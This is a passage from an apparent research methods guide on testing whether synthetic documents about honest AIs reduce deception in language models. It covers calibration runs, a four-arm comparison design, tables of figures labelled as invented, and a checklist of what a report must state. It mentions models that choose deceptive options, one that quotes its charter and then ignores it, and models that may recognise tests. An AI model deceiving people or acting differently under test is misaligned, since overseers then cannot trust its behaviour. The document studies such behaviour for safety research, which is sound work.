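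Someone also has to check each set as a whole, because a pattern that looks reasonable in any single text can dominate the collection. Google DeepMind found this when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on model-written chats meant to teach it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example was sensible, but the model started asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". If every story about an honest AI ends in a confession, a model might learn to confess rather than to be honest. Google DeepMind now has a language model list the recurring patterns in batches of text, merge the lists, and count each pattern in a larger sample. Running the same count on all three sets would show whether they share patterns.

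The near tests should resemble the documents, while the far tests should involve kinds of deception that the documents never mention, including some in agentic tasks. Some failures, such as a model abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, appear only over several turns.

Baines and colleagues set the prices in their shipping task so that the control model chose about evenly between the two rules, which left room for a shift toward either rule. The researcher can do the same here by adjusting how much the AI gains by deceiving. Baines and colleagues also recommend including easy cases with an obvious answer. In an early version of their task, the charter didn't always settle the choice, and the models defaulted to the cheapest crew. An honesty test would have a similar flaw if the deceptive option were usually the longer or more helpful one.

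### Calibrating on small models

The researcher trains three 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on an open corpus, with different seeds. Three more runs use the same seeds and data order but replace 200 million of the 20 billion tokens with target documents, spread evenly through training. The researcher then continues training from the final checkpoint of each of the first three models in two separate runs of 400 million tokens, one on the same target documents mixed equally with replay and one on replay alone. The continued runs should follow the type of schedule planned for the main study. All the models get the same short instruction stage, so the researcher can calculate the ratio before and after it.

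Models this small can't follow long scenarios, so the calibration needs short ones and should compare the probabilities the model assigns to the honest and deceptive continuations. Even that may not be enough, since no dose of documents changed the choices of Baines and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model. If the from-scratch effect is close to zero, the calibration has failed and there is no ratio to report.

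The table shows invented results, as the percentage of scenarios in which the model prefers the deceptive continuation.

| Invented figures | Untreated | Documents throughout | F | Sham run | Documents continued | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 46 | 33 | −13 | 45 | 35 | −10 |
| Seed 2 | 49 | 30 | −19 | 48 | 36 | −12 |
| Seed 3 | 44 | 31 | −13 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| Average | 46.3 | 31.3 | −15 | 46 | 34 | −12 |

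The transfer ratio is R = −12 / −15 = 0.8. To find its uncertainty, take any candidate value r and calculate, for each seed,

dᵢ = Cᵢ − r·Fᵢ.

If r is the true ratio, the three values should average zero apart from chance. The 95% interval contains every r for which

|mean of d| ≤ 4.30 · s / √3,

where s is the standard deviation of the three values and 4.30 is the t-value for three seeds. Here it runs from 0.4 to 2.0. The two designs clearly agree on the sign, but continued pretraining might capture less than half of the from-scratch effect or nearly double it. Three more seeds with the same averages and spread would narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 1.1, for another 3% of a full run. That is probably the best use of any spare compute. Adding test questions wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

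A ratio from a 1-billion-parameter model may not hold at larger scale. The calibration models train on 20 tokens per parameter, while Nemotron 3 Super trained on about 2,000 per active parameter. Long pretraining can make a model respond less to new text, but a larger model may need fewer examples, so the error could go in either direction. Dividing the large model's effect by 0.8 would therefore not give a reliable from-scratch estimate.

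Two checks take little compute. Repeating the calibration with 300 million parameters and 6 billion tokens takes 9% of the original's compute and shows whether R changes with size. Tice and colleagues have released their 6.9-billion-parameter models and test questions, so anyone can calculate R on only the deception questions without training anything, though with only one seed per condition.

The ratio also applies only to the target documents. Tice and colleagues found opposite signs for misaligned documents after post-training, so measuring the effect of deceptive examples requires three separate from-scratch runs, at 1.6% of a full run.

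### Four arms and what each rules out

The main study has three runs in each of four arms. The dose should be chosen using a pilot series, and the checkpoint should be probed before any run starts to audit its earlier training.

| Arm | Training text | Explanation that a comparison with this arm rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham run | Replay only | More training, a new learning-rate cycle or the replay text changed the model |
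| Unrelated documents | Half replay, half documents on city planning | Any model-written documents would have done the same |
| Target documents | Half replay, half documents about honest AIs | (The treatment) |
| Opposite documents | Half replay, half documents about deceptive AIs | Any documents about AI and deception would have done the same |

Let B be the log-odds of a deceptive choice in the untouched checkpoint, and S, U, T and O the averages for the four arms in the order of the table. The total change, T − B, is the sum of four parts:

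- **Training effect:** S − B
- **Style effect:** U − S
- **Subject effect:** (T + O)/2 − U
- **Content effect:** (T − O)/2

Only the content effect is relevant to the question about honest AIs, and interpreting it requires assuming that the honest and deceptive documents are equally persuasive. Comparing the target arm with the untouched checkpoint measures all four parts combined. OpenAI and Kutasov et al. both used baselines that skipped the document stage, so their comparisons include the training effect. The untouched checkpoint is also a single model, so it can't show how much results vary between runs. It is still worth testing, because a large gap between B and S suggests that the schedule or replay text is disturbing the model.

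A sham run isn't always sufficient either. Baines and colleagues tested their 12-billion-parameter models after 50 million tokens of documents and general instruction data, but before any examples of the shipping task. The model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the model trained on profit documents and 7% for the replay-only control. The profit model's rate was more than three times the control's, but 79% of the control's answers were unreadable, compared with 5% or 6% for the other two models. Among answers that named either the charter's crew or the cheapest one, the charter's share was 70% for the control, 69% for the charter model and 39% for the profit model. An arm with unrelated documents would have shown whether synthetic documents on any topic make the answers more readable. Every study should report the share of unreadable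 answers in each arm.

The study has three seeds per arm and treats each seed's average as one data point, as Anthropic did for the error bars in its four-seed study of model specifications. If all four arms have about the same standard deviation s across seeds, pooling them gives a 95% margin of 1.9s for the difference between two arms. That is about 6 points if s is 3, but 15 points if s is 8, as it was for Baines and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter controls.

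All twelve models also need tests for damage. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to show a particular trait, and found that most had become less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions, often with little change on MMLU. Models trained on synthetic documents also mentioned the fictional AI or laboratory from those documents in 15% of 18,584 completions. Commenters on the post dispute how serious this is. One points out that a model trained to be, say, poetic should be expected to follow instructions less well. In a study of honesty, though, any such change is a side effect. One easy test is to count invented names in replies to unrelated prompts.

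### Reading four possible results

The figures below are invented percentages of deceptive choices. Before post-training, the untouched checkpoint scores 48% on every test.

| Invented result | Sham | Unrelated | Target | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham and target move together | 36 | 37 | 35 | 38 |
| Only near tests move: near | 47 | 46 | 25 | 63 |
| Only near tests move: far | 45 | 44 | 43 | 46 |
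| Both directions move the same way | 46 | 45 | 30 | 33 |
| Effect vanishes: before post-training | 46 | 46 | 27 | 61 |
| Effect vanishes: after post-training | 31 | 30 | 30 | 32 |

If the sham and target runs change the score by about the same amount, the documents had almost no effect. Comparing the target run only with the untouched checkpoint would have wrongly attributed the 13-point improvement, from 48% to 35%, to the documents. The replay text is the first thing to examine because it may contain instruction data or examples of honest assistants.

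If scores change only on the near tests, the documents changed the model's answers about situations like those in the documents. The researcher can report this but shouldn't describe the model as more honest. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern with chat data. Training on scenarios built like their tests lowered misconduct on those tests, but not on a separate automated audit. Before accepting this reading, the researcher should confirm that the far tests can detect a change, for example by prompting the model to be strictly honest. Baines and colleagues tried several prompts on finished models, and only the full text of the charter clearly raised charter-following. This showed that the test could detect a change and that the weaker reminders had failed.

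When both directions move the same way, the effect comes from the stories' subject rather than the AI's conduct in them. In the table, the subject effect is −13.5 points and the content effect is only −1.5. OpenAI's chat results showed this pattern on some tests. The documents may have made misalignment more salient to the model, or just made the model better at recognising tests. Counting how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested in each arm, and repeating the comparison with more realistic scenarios, would help distinguish these explanations. A developer might still want to use the documents, but not because they describe honest AIs.

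An effect can vanish after post-training for at least two reasons. If all four arms end near zero, the test has become too easy, and the documents may still matter on a harder one. If they all end at 30%, as in the table, post-training has probably overridden the documents. It may have removed the behaviour but left the knowledge. After reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues' charter model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

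The result also depends on the type of post-training. The improvement Kutasov and colleagues found lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so a null result after one post-training pipeline doesn't show that the effect would vanish under another. It also doesn't show that including the documents from the start of training would have failed, unless the calibration models also lost the effect in both designs.

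### What the report must state

A reader can judge the substitution only if the report gives:

- the exact checkpoint, what its developer discloses about the training data, and the results of any probes before training
- the number of distinct target tokens, the number of passes, their share of each batch, and the total length of the run
- how the researchers produced each set of documents, with samples and the patterns they found
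- the source of the replay text, and whether it includes instruction data
- the starting, peak and final learning rates, warmup, batch size, number of steps and treatment of the optimizer state
- whether training changed all the weights or only small added matrices
- results for every arm and for the untouched checkpoint, including unreadable answers
- the result for each seed, and what the seeds varied
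- how closely each test resembles the documents, and which test the researchers had named as the main one before training
- effects in both percentage points and log-odds
- when each measurement took place, what training came between the documents and the test, and whether it included safety data
- changes in general ability, instruction-following and refusals, and any leaked training text
- C, F and R from the calibration, with the interval for R and the model size, or a plain statement that nobody has run the from-scratch comparison
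- whether the conclusion concerns the sign, the ranking or the size of a from-scratch effect, or only the effect of adding the documents late
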